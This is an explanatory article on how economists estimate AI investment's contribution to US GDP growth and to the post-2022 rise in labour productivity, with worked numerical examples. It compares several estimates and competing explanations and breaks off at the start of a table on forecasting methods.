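Technology companies have spent enough on data centres to affect US economic growth, but economists disagree about the size of the effect. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, in the first half of 2025. Without that investment, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put AI's share of growth at 39% over a slightly longer period. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

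| | Period | What counts as AI investment | Subtracts imports? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | No | 92% of growth |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months of 2025 | The same, plus research and data centres | No | 39% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "basically zero" |

### How one more quarter halves the share

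Gizmodo attributes the 39% to the third quarter of 2025 alone. But *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026) describes its results as covering the first nine months of the year, and the share could hardly have been that high in the third quarter alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, puts investment in information-processing equipment and software at about 4% of GDP. This investment grew at an annual rate of 5.4% in the third quarter, which would have added about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth (0.04 × 5.4). GDP grew by 4.3%, so a 39% share would have been 1.7 points. Research and data-centre construction would have had to supply the other 1.5 points.

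The choice of period explains most of the gap between 92% and 39%. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew by 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%, so Furman's 92% is about 1.5 points. If we add the third quarter to his calculation, the share becomes

*(1.5 + 1.5 + 0.2) ÷ (−0.6 + 3.8 + 4.3) = 43%.*

The share fell because the rest of the economy grew quickly that summer while technology investment slowed down.

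Revisions can change the share too. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows revised growth of 0.1% and 4.0% for the first two quarters of 2025. If technology investment still contributed 1.5 percentage points, Furman's 92% falls to a little over 70%. Percentage points are a safer measure than shares, which become huge or meaningless when growth is close to zero.

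### Why economists subtract imports

Economists can calculate GDP from what people and organisations spend:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.*

Suppose a company pays $100 for a server, of which $80 goes to foreign manufacturers and $20 to American firms that assemble and install it. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80, so GDP rises by $20. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes $80 of foreign production, not because buying foreign parts makes the US economy smaller.

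Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from abroad. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, but Carpinelli and colleagues explain that Asian factories make most of the chips and many finished servers arrive from Mexico and Vietnam. They subtracted technology imports from technology investment and compared the result with consumer spending. The contributions below are in percentage points.

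| 2025 | GDP growth | Technology investment, after imports | Consumer spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First quarter | −0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second quarter | 3.8% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

After subtracting imports, technology investment contributed an average of 0.45 percentage points to growth over the first half of the year, or 28% of the total. That is less than a third of Furman's share. Carpinelli and colleagues put the share for all nine months at around 20%, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%. Either share is large for spending that makes up only 4% of GDP.

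The adjustment is less reliable for a single quarter, because companies may import equipment long before they install it. For example, the imported parts of our server might arrive in March and sit in a warehouse until May.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equipment investment | 0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Inventories | +$80 | −$80 | 0 |
| Imports | −$80 | 0 | −$80 |
| GDP | 0 | +$20 | +$20 |

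An analyst who compares only equipment and imports will conclude that AI lowered GDP by $80 in the first quarter and raised it by $100 in the second. This matters for early 2025 because companies were stocking up before new tariffs. Computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, more than twice as fast as investment in computers.

### What else the categories contain

The national accounts have no entry for AI, so economists use categories that also include other things:

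- **Information-processing equipment** includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers, as Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, points out.
- **Computers and peripheral equipment** is narrower, but it combines data-centre servers with ordinary office computers.
- **Software** covers every kind, including a hospital's booking system or a shop's accounts package.
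- **Power facilities** include electrical equipment for factories and utilities that have nothing to do with AI.
- **Communication equipment** includes the networks inside data centres, but also mobile phone and broadcasting equipment.

Software matters most, because companies invest about three times as much in it as in computers. They were also increasing their software spending long before ChatGPT. Suppose a country's software investment used to grow by $8 billion a year and now grows by $12 billion. Counting all the growth would credit AI with $12 billion, while counting only the growth above the old trend would credit it with $4 billion. The second method comes closer to comparing investment with what it would have been without AI, but Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board warn that it becomes less reliable over time as other trends affect spending.

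Companies' reports of capital spending don't measure AI investment accurately either. Amazon is consistently the largest spender, but at the end of 2025 servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment, before depreciation. Much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries. Capital spending can also understate AI investment, because technology companies increasingly lease data centres that other firms have built.

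### The Federal Reserve staff's method

In July 2026 Soto and colleagues published a method that anyone can repeat with official data. They add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment, then subtract net imports (imports minus exports) of computers, peripherals and parts.

A category's contribution to growth is its share of GDP in the previous quarter multiplied by its growth at an annual rate, plus a small correction. In symbols,

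*C*ₜ = 400 × (*N*ₜ₋₁ ÷ *Y*ₜ₋₁) × (*R*ₜ ÷ *R*ₜ₋₁ − 1) + (*N*ₜ ÷ *Y*ₜ) × [100 × (*g*⁴ − 1) − 400 × (*g* − 1)].

Here *C* is the contribution in percentage points, *N* is spending on the category and *Y* is GDP, both in current dollars. *R* is inflation-adjusted spending on the category, and *g* is this quarter's inflation-adjusted GDP divided by last quarter's. The subscripts *t* and *t* − 1 mean this quarter and the one before.

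The 400 turns quarterly growth into a yearly percentage. If investment in computers makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, it contributes 400 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.4 points. The correction accounts for compounding, which official annual rates include but the first part of the formula leaves out by simply multiplying quarterly growth by four. If GDP grows by 0.5% in the quarter, the correction for computers is less than a thousandth of a point.

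Some imported computers go to households, and these don't belong in a calculation about investment. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply the trade shares in the first part of the formula by a weight:

*w*ₜ = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods).

The calculation covers imports and exports as a whole, excluding food and vehicles. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reported the results. The early 2026 figure before subtracting imports is the sum of the other two figures.

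| | Investment, before imports | Net imports | After imports | GDP growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 | 2.1% |

AI investment contributed five times as much to US economic growth in early 2026 as in late 2025. But its share of growth fell from 70% (using the latest GDP figure for late 2025) to 35%.

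The weight probably makes the subtraction too small. If capital goods are 60% of the total, the method counts only 60% of the growth in computer imports. But if that growth came entirely from AI servers, all of it should count. The subtraction for late 2025 would then be about 1.0 points instead of 0.61, and the net contribution would be −0.3 points instead of 0.14.

The method also leaves out many other imports. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. About half of these were computer hardware. The rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, some of which probably went into the data centres and power facilities that Soto and colleagues count as investment.

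Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the "zero" estimate and uses official figures to put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points. It argues that Goldman Sachs left out data-centre buildings, equipment other than computers, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. The Bank of Italy and Federal Reserve estimates for the four quarters average about 0.3 points, although their methods differ. A contribution of a few tenths of a point is therefore better supported than either zero or nearly all of growth.

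### The latest figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown attributes the revision partly to investment in AI and software, but the bureau also raised its estimate of AI-related imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted.

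Counting AI imports without the matching investment can make AI appear to slow the economy. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. It concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. In the server example, this is like counting the $80 of imports but not the $100 of investment. Some of the equipment may also have been bought early to avoid a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, which the article says was due to start in December.

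Chinn's August post on Econbrowser, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), found a similar balance between investment and imports in recent quarters, except for the second quarter of 2026. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, measured growth over the year to that quarter under three definitions.

| What counts | Share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 |
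|---|---:|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
| Computers, peripherals and software | 44% |
| Computers, peripherals, software and data centres, minus net imports of computers and semiconductors | 36% |

Knightley considers the last measure the fairest, but he thinks it is slightly too high because it counts all growth in computers and software as AI. His own estimate is about a third.

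His estimate is higher than Chinn's partly because he includes data-centre construction and offsets imports with exports of computers and chips. US exports of technology products nearly doubled in two years, from $9 billion to $17 billion a month, while imports tripled to $60 billion. He also adjusts trade for inflation using a US producer price index for electronic components. If that index rose faster than the prices of imported servers, his method would understate the growth in imports and overstate AI's contribution.

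Subtracting all computer and chip imports, as Chinn does, can understate AI's contribution, because some of those computers are laptops for households and some of the chips go into American-made cars. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026) still puts AI's current net contribution to growth at only about 0.1 percentage points.

### What would have happened without the boom

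All these estimates divide up the growth that occurred. They don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI investment, because other spending might have taken its place. An electrician who wired a data centre might otherwise have wired a hospital. The electrician's work is counted as part of AI's contribution to growth, although GDP could have been about the same without the investment.

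Furman made this point when he published his 92%. He reasoned that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, which would have helped other sectors to grow. In "very rough terms", he thought this growth might have replaced about half of what the boom added. Half of the boom's 1.5 points is 0.75, so growth without it would have been about 0.85% instead of 0.1%. On that reasoning, the boom accounts for a little under half of growth in the first half of 2025. Halving the Bank of Italy's figure, which subtracts imports, would leave about 0.2 points, or 14%.

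There are signs that AI has displaced other investment. Knightley finds that business investment outside computing and software was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, from late 2024 to early 2026. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that companies in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Demand for chips has also pushed up the prices of computers and related equipment, which rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 after falling for decades.

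But AI may not have caused all of the fall in other investment. Baker partly attributes the shortage of construction workers to deportations, and Knightley notes that construction of semiconductor factories slowed after a government subsidy programme ended. Many people blame AI spending for most of the one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates over the past year. Baker is unsure, because the rise may just reflect investors' expectation that the Federal Reserve will keep its own rate higher.

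The Federal Reserve could cancel out AI's contribution to growth even if companies have plenty of workers and materials. If AI spending makes the economy grow fast enough to threaten higher inflation, the Fed may raise interest rates, or cut them less, until other spending slows by a similar amount. Morningstar argues that the AI boom would then mainly raise interest rates rather than growth. This could change once AI makes the economy more productive, because output could then grow with less pressure on prices.

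The accounting estimate can also be too low because it leaves out the income other people earn when builders and engineers spend their wages on meals, cars and rent. Chinn thinks this effect may be small for imported equipment, but data centres and power stations are a possible exception because local workers have to build them.

### Services, shareholders and missing output

Investment figures include the construction of a data centre but not what it produces afterwards. A household's payment for a chatbot counts as consumption, and a foreign company's rental of computing from a data centre in Ohio counts as an export. A carmaker's chatbot subscription does not add to GDP directly, because the national accounts treat it as a cost of making cars.

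Carpinelli and colleagues argue that sales of these services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment does. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Cloud companies rent one out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and spend about $0.2 million a year running it. At those prices, the rack pays for itself in less than a year.

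This calculation assumes full use and published prices, though large customers often negotiate their own contracts. It also assumes that most of the services go to final users rather than other businesses, which the available data can't confirm. If OpenAI rents computers to train a model, the cost counts as research investment, so an estimate that already includes research should not count it again. A data centre adds to the level of GDP every year it earns revenue, but it adds to growth only in periods when its sales increase.

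Carpinelli and colleagues tried to capture services by measuring what technology industries produce instead of what buyers spend. Computer manufacturing, data services and computer systems design together contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. That was about 40% of growth in the half-year, compared with 28% for investment after subtracting imports. But these industries also do much work unrelated to AI, such as setting up a company's email.

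AI also affects spending through the stock market. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and their holidays and restaurant meals count as ordinary consumption in the national accounts. Knightley estimates that Americans spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release, which gives roughly $500 billion of extra spending. He spreads this over three and a half years, which comes to about 0.44% of GDP a year.

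That estimate attributes the entire $33 trillion to AI, although the total includes new savings and shares in companies that owe little to AI. The estimate may still be too low, because economists often express such effects as extra spending every year. If the 1.5 cents is an annual figure, the effect would be more than three times as large. Bigot and Espic, whom Chinn cites, attribute about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth of all kinds. Chinn calculates that losing this boost would reduce GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point. If half of the boost came from AI, shareholders' spending would have added about as much to growth in 2025 as AI investment did after subtracting imports.

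Official statistics may also leave out some of what AI companies produce. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that statisticians could misclassify AI servers as parts used up in production instead of lasting equipment. In the server example, investment would not rise but imports would still rise by $80, so GDP would appear to fall by $80 when it had really risen by $20. The statistics may also leave out some of the value of American chip design when a foreign factory makes the product.

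*AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a September 2025 Goldman Sachs estimate of the output missing from official GDP. The bank's economists started with the rise in AI companies' revenue since 2022, then subtracted price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. This left $160 billion of extra US output. They calculated that official GDP included only $45 billion of it, partly because the accounts treat a chip as an input and count it only when someone buys the finished product.

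The $160 billion equalled about 0.7% of GDP, or 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 points in the official figures. AI's real contribution could therefore be about three times Goldman's low estimate of its measured contribution. The higher figure depends on how well company accounts separate AI from other business, and on Goldman's judgement of how much of the revenue came from US production.

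## The rise in US labour productivity after 2022

Building data centres adds to GDP growth only while spending on them keeps rising. To make a country richer in the long run, AI has to raise labour productivity (output per hour worked). US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by about 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. It also grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Ten years at the faster rate would leave output per hour about 11% higher than ten years at the slower one. The Congressional Budget Office already includes gains from AI in its forecasts, but economists disagree about whether AI has caused any of the rise so far.

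### How big the rise is

The size of the increase depends on the starting date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compares whole business cycles. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) gives the bureau's figures.

| Periods compared | Earlier growth | Recent growth | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013–19 and since 2022 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.1 points |
| 2007–19 and since late 2019 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.7 points |

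Measuring from 2022 gives a bigger increase partly because productivity was unusually low then. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, attributes the slump to that year's surge in hiring. If productivity falls by 2% and recovers over the next three years, the recovery alone adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth measured from the low point.

Errors in counting hours may also account for some of the rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The bureau corrects its payroll survey with unemployment-insurance records. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, points out that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the survey but leave them out of those records. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 units an hour, and a correction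 removes from the data two people who are still working. Measured output per worker then rises from 10 units an hour to 10.2. Fleming thinks this effect may have grown in 2024 and 2025, but does not estimate its size.

### The case for AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer-support study, is the best-known economist to credit AI with the rise. In February 2026 he argued that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", in which that investment pays off (Fortune, 2026). The timing fits, since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and experiments have found that AI speeds up many kinds of work.

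A 2025 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that those time savings could raise productivity across the economy by 1.1%, according to *America's productivity boom started before AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This is a total gain rather than an extra 1.1 points every year. Growing 1.1 points a year faster since the end of 2022 would have raised productivity by about 4% by autumn 2026, so the saved time could explain roughly a quarter of the rise. It could explain more if AI use has grown since the study, or less if workers did not turn the time into extra output.

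Technology companies provide some of the best evidence for AI's role. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that since generative AI arrived, the information sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the whole economy's. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, told clients that technology companies' output rose in late 2025 while their employment fell. He accepted that earlier job cuts had probably reversed overhiring during the pandemic, but noted that the cuts continued even as the industry boomed.

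These companies also use AI most. Fleming cites research on S&P 500 companies, which found that in 2025 half of the technology firms had built AI deeply into their processes, compared with fewer than 6% of the others. But they also sell AI, so a boom in demand for their products can raise their output per hour whether or not AI helps their own staff. These companies also make up a small part of the economy. If a sector that produces 6% of national output raises its productivity growth by 5 percentage points, it adds only 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

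### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and two other economists, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, have also explained why a useful technology may at first seem to lower productivity. Companies have to retrain staff, organise their data and redesign their work before they benefit. This work is an investment, but statisticians count the hours it takes and miss much of what it produces. Measured productivity dips and later climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

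In this invented example, a company has 100 workers, and five of them spend two years redesigning its processes around AI. The last column values their redesign work at what they could otherwise have produced.

| | Workers making goods | Goods per worker | Measured output | Output including redesign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Year 1 | 95 | 10 | 950 | 1,000 |
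| Year 2 | 95 | 11 | 1,045 | 1,100 |
| Year 3 | 100 | 11 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Total hours stay the same, so productivity changes by the same percentage as output. Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year, although the company is no less productive. It rises by 5% in the third year only because five people have gone back to making goods. Official figures can therefore understate productivity growth while companies are investing and overstate it once they stop.

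The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed, but it fits less well with the idea that AI caused a rise that began within months of ChatGPT's release. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, notes in *The AI Moment?* that electricity took nearly 100 years to transform the economy after the first currents were generated (Daly, 2026). Companies may now be benefiting from older machine learning, which would help explain the timing, but in Fleming's figures only 15% of the large technology firms and 2% of the others had built AI deeply into their processes by 2021.

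The theory is also hard to test without an estimate of the hidden investment, because an economist could attribute falling productivity to the investment phase and rising productivity to the returns on that investment.

Several economists who expect large gains from AI think the gains so far are small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small and that the recent rise mostly began before generative AI spread. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

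### Workers kept through the pandemic

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that most of the rise came from employers shedding surplus staff. He says many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. As they let the extra workers go, or did not replace those who left, they produced the same output in fewer hours.

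His argument starts with growth accounting, which divides output growth between labour, capital and a remainder. Labour productivity growth is approximately

*output growth − growth in hours.*

If output keeps growing by 2.5% a year while growth in hours slows from 1.2% to 0.1%, productivity growth rises from 1.3% to 2.4%. Something close to this happened. CSIS finds that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed.

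For total factor productivity (TFP), the calculation also subtracts capital:

*TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth).*

If labour's share is 60%, a 1.3-point slowdown in labour growth adds about 0.8 points to TFP growth when nothing else changes. Luck calculates that the slowdown in labour growth was large enough to account for the whole measured increase in TFP growth.

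This arithmetic can't show why companies needed fewer hours. A company that replaces ten clerks with AI and one that lets ten idle clerks go will each produce the same output as before with fewer people. Luck accepts this, but adds that growth in capital slowed too, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology. He allows that the two could fit together if official figures badly mismeasure investment in things like software and reorganisation, and supporters of the J-curve think they do.

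Luck compares both output and productivity with those in earlier booms. From 1995 to 2000, as businesses adopted the internet, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%. But after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity jumped mainly because employers cut hours faster than output fell. He thinks the present resembles 2009. It also looks different from the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because hours were still rising then.

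The comparison is useful, but Luck overstates it when he says that hours are falling today. Hours grew at an annual rate of 0.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and, on the first estimate, 0.1% in the third. Fewer immigrants and an ageing population may also have left employers with fewer people to hire. When workers are scarce, a technology boom could happen without the fast growth in both output and hours that the United States had in the 1990s.

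Shedding workers can also raise productivity only until the surplus is gone. A company with 105 workers that needs only 100 can raise output per worker by 5% in total. For this to explain the whole 1.1-point increase from the end of 2022 to autumn 2026, employers would have had to start with about 4% more labour than they needed. A surplus of that size is possible after a pandemic, but each further year of fast growth would require a larger one, making the explanation less plausible.

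### Comparing industries

If AI caused the rise, industries that use it heavily should have improved most. If companies were shedding surplus workers, the biggest changes should be in industries that had kept the most. Luck tested both ideas with regressions of roughly this form:

*slowdown in hours = a + b × workers retained + c × AI exposure + error.*

Each industry is one observation. The coefficient *b* shows whether industries that kept more surplus workers through 2021 later had a sharper slowdown in hours, after allowing for AI exposure. The coefficient *c* shows whether industries more exposed to AI did, after allowing for surplus workers. He tried six measures of AI exposure, including one that Anthropic built from about two million conversations with Claude.

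Retention clearly predicted the slowdown, whether or not the regression included AI. None of the AI measures did, and none predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated by 2024. This is the strongest part of the analysis because it tests the two explanations against each other instead of relying on timing.

However, the retention result concerns hours, and an industry can cut hours because its sales have fallen, without becoming more productive. A data error could also create part of the link. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021 and later corrected this, the industry would seem to have kept too many workers and then shed them.

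The failure to find an effect of AI is also limited as evidence. Luck's detailed industry data end in 2024, when few companies used AI extensively, and AI may have affected later figures. Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a study compared 30 industries with high AI exposure and 30 with low exposure, where productivity growth typically differs from the average by 3 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 1.5 points either way, so a real gain of half a point from AI would probably go unnoticed. Luck recognises this and says only that AI had not changed the productivity of whole industries by 2024.

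Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by AI exposure, with information, finance and professional services in the high group, and construction, utilities, transport and hospitality in the low group. Productivity grew faster in the high group, but the three groups' trends have been fairly steady over time, so the high group's lead mostly predates generative AI. If annual productivity growth rose from 2.5% to 3% in exposed industries and from 0.5% to 1% in the others, the gap would still be 2 percentage points, and AI exposure would not explain why growth sped up in both.

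Soto and colleagues say that a widening gap could be an early sign of gains from AI, but exposed industries might pull ahead for other reasons. The comparison could also miss gains that spread to less exposed industries, such as when a builder's suppliers use AI to cut delivery times.

Retail trade and the group that includes farming, forestry and fishing led growth in TFP in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases*, and neither is an obvious candidate for gains from AI. In 2025 labour productivity rose by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail, but it rose in only half of 30 selected service industries. Shops and wholesalers use machine learning to manage stock, but a good harvest or a new warehouse can raise productivity without AI.

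### Remote work

Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist known for his research on working from home, thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the rise than AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Bloom cites trials in which people working from home were more productive, partly because they wasted less time in the office and did not have to commute. Bloom adds that remote work helps people start businesses and allows more people to take jobs. He also points out that productivity growth rose after 2020, as remote work spread.

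Remote work became common early enough to explain a rise that began before generative AI. But most of the evidence for a national effect is its timing, and many other things changed in 2020. Some of the benefits of remote work also don't raise output per hour. Statisticians don't count commuting as work, so a shorter commute leaves productivity unchanged unless people produce more in their working hours. If they spend the saved time working and nobody records it, measured productivity rises but true productivity does not. When a parent takes a job because it is remote, both output and hours go up.

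Remote work also does not easily explain why productivity growth has stayed high. Moving from the office to the home should raise productivity once, over a year or two, although new businesses could take longer to have an effect. More than half of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, now require employees to be in the office full-time, and productivity has kept rising. Comparing industries might not separate the effects of remote work from those of AI, because the office jobs that people can do at home are often the ones most exposed to AI. For the same reason, the weak results for AI exposure are some evidence against a large effect from remote work.

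### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

Productivity can also rise because a company uses the same people and equipment more intensively. Suppose a factory gets more orders, so its staff work faster and its machines stand idle less often. Output rises by 5% while recorded hours and the number of machines stay the same. Ordinary TFP then rises by 5%, although the factory's production methods have not improved.

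The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove this effect:

*adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in how intensively firms use labour and capital.*

In the factory, adjusted TFP would not change. Across the whole economy, adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The AI boom may have contributed to heavier use of workers and machines. Furman estimates, using a Federal Reserve model, that data-centre investment and the related rise in share prices have raised GDP by 0.6% and cut unemployment by 0.3 points. By this estimate, the boom raised output by more than employment, even though the calculation leaves out any productivity gain from using AI.

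Labour productivity also rises when workers have more equipment, a gain that TFP excludes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output grew by 2.6% in 2025, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. These figures imply that capital has a weight of about 0.4, so the extra capital per unit of labour added about 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth (0.4 × 1.6). Some of that capital was AI equipment. AI could therefore have raised output per hour even with near-zero adjusted TFP growth, as long as the gain came from adding expensive equipment rather than from using resources better.

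The bureau's own TFP measure, which does not adjust for intensity of use, grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Its growth slowed in both years while AI use was spreading, which counts against the argument from timing. The slowdown would still be consistent with the J-curve if companies were still making investments that official figures miss.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the economy has entered a lasting boom, using a statistical model in which growth switches between periods with a high average and periods with a low one. At the end of 2025, the estimated probability of being in a high-growth period was 57% using labour productivity but only 21% using adjusted TFP.

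The bank is still cautiously optimistic because the two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of adjusted TFP around the middle of 1996, early in a long boom. When the bank's economists ran their model using only data up to 1997, the probabilities were rising but inconclusive, and labour productivity again gave the more hopeful result. People at the time knew even less. Daly recalls that the figures released in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and that only later revisions revealed one that had begun before 1995.

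This resemblance is a reason not to rule out a boom, but it is weak evidence that one has started, because it relies on a single episode in which a boom followed. To judge how well the pattern predicts booms, economists would also have to check how often labour productivity grew faster than adjusted TFP and no boom followed.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The three explanations can all be partly right. Companies might have shed surplus workers in 2023 and 2024, for example, and begun to benefit from AI in 2026. But each implies something different about what happens next and where the gains should appear.

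| Observation | If AI is the cause | If shedding surplus workers is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies start hiring normally again | Productivity growth stays high | Growth falls back | Little change |
| Differences between industries | Heavy users of AI pull further ahead | Gains are largest where firms kept most surplus staff | Gains are largest where most jobs moved home, starting in 2020 |
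| Differences between similar companies | Those that adopt AI pull ahead afterwards | Those that had more surplus staff improve most | Those that end remote work fall behind |
| Adjusted TFP | Growth picks up, perhaps after a delay | Growth stays low | One rise soon after 2020 |

Some of these tests are already possible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* now covers 2025, a year beyond Luck's industry data. Repeating his regressions with the newer figures would be a fairer test of AI's effect, especially if they measured each industry's actual use of AI rather than its potential use.

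A few more quarters of fast growth would count against the idea that companies are only shedding surplus workers, but would not by themselves show that AI is responsible. Estimates for individual quarters are also unreliable. Reuters reports that the bureau raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9% in about a month.

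## How attribution errors enter forecasts and public budgets

Mistakes about what AI has already done matter more when people base predictions of its future effects on them. Economists use measured time savings to forecast national growth, and AI researchers often assume that past improvements in training methods will continue. Governments base their borrowing partly on the growth they expect.

### The task formula

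Many forecasts of AI's effect on the economy use one multiplication:

*productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.*

If tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978.

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the formula to estimate how much AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. His inputs were roughly these:

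- AI could help with 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- For 23% of those tasks, using AI would be worth the cost within ten years.
- On these tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27%.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks.

The share of tasks affected is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, and the average cost saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%. Multiplying them gives

*0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071,*

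or about 0.7% over the whole decade, less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

OECD economists assumed that AI would affect 30% of tasks, that firms would profitably automate 20% of those, and that costs would fall by 30%, according to a summary by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. Each assumption is less than twice as large as Acemoglu's equivalent, but multiplied together they give 1.8% over ten years, two and a half times his figure.

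*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that the 27% saving is an average from two experiments. In one, professional writers finished tasks about 40% faster with AI. The other was the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an early version of which found that agents solved 14% more problems an hour with AI. That study shows how a weak comparison could distort a national forecast. Before any adjustment, agents with the assistant solved 47% more problems an hour than agents without it, which means they spent 32% less time per problem. Averaging that 32% with the writers' 40% would give a saving of 36% and raise the forecast for the whole economy from 0.7% to 0.9%.

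### Why Anthropic's estimate is so much higher

Anthropic's researchers applied the same approach to conversations with Claude. They multiplied the share of tasks, 11%, by the natural logarithm of a fivefold speed-up and got an estimate of almost 18%, or about 1.8 percentage points a year over ten years. The table starts from Acemoglu's figure and adds one change at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

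| Change | Gain over ten years |
|---|---:|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% |
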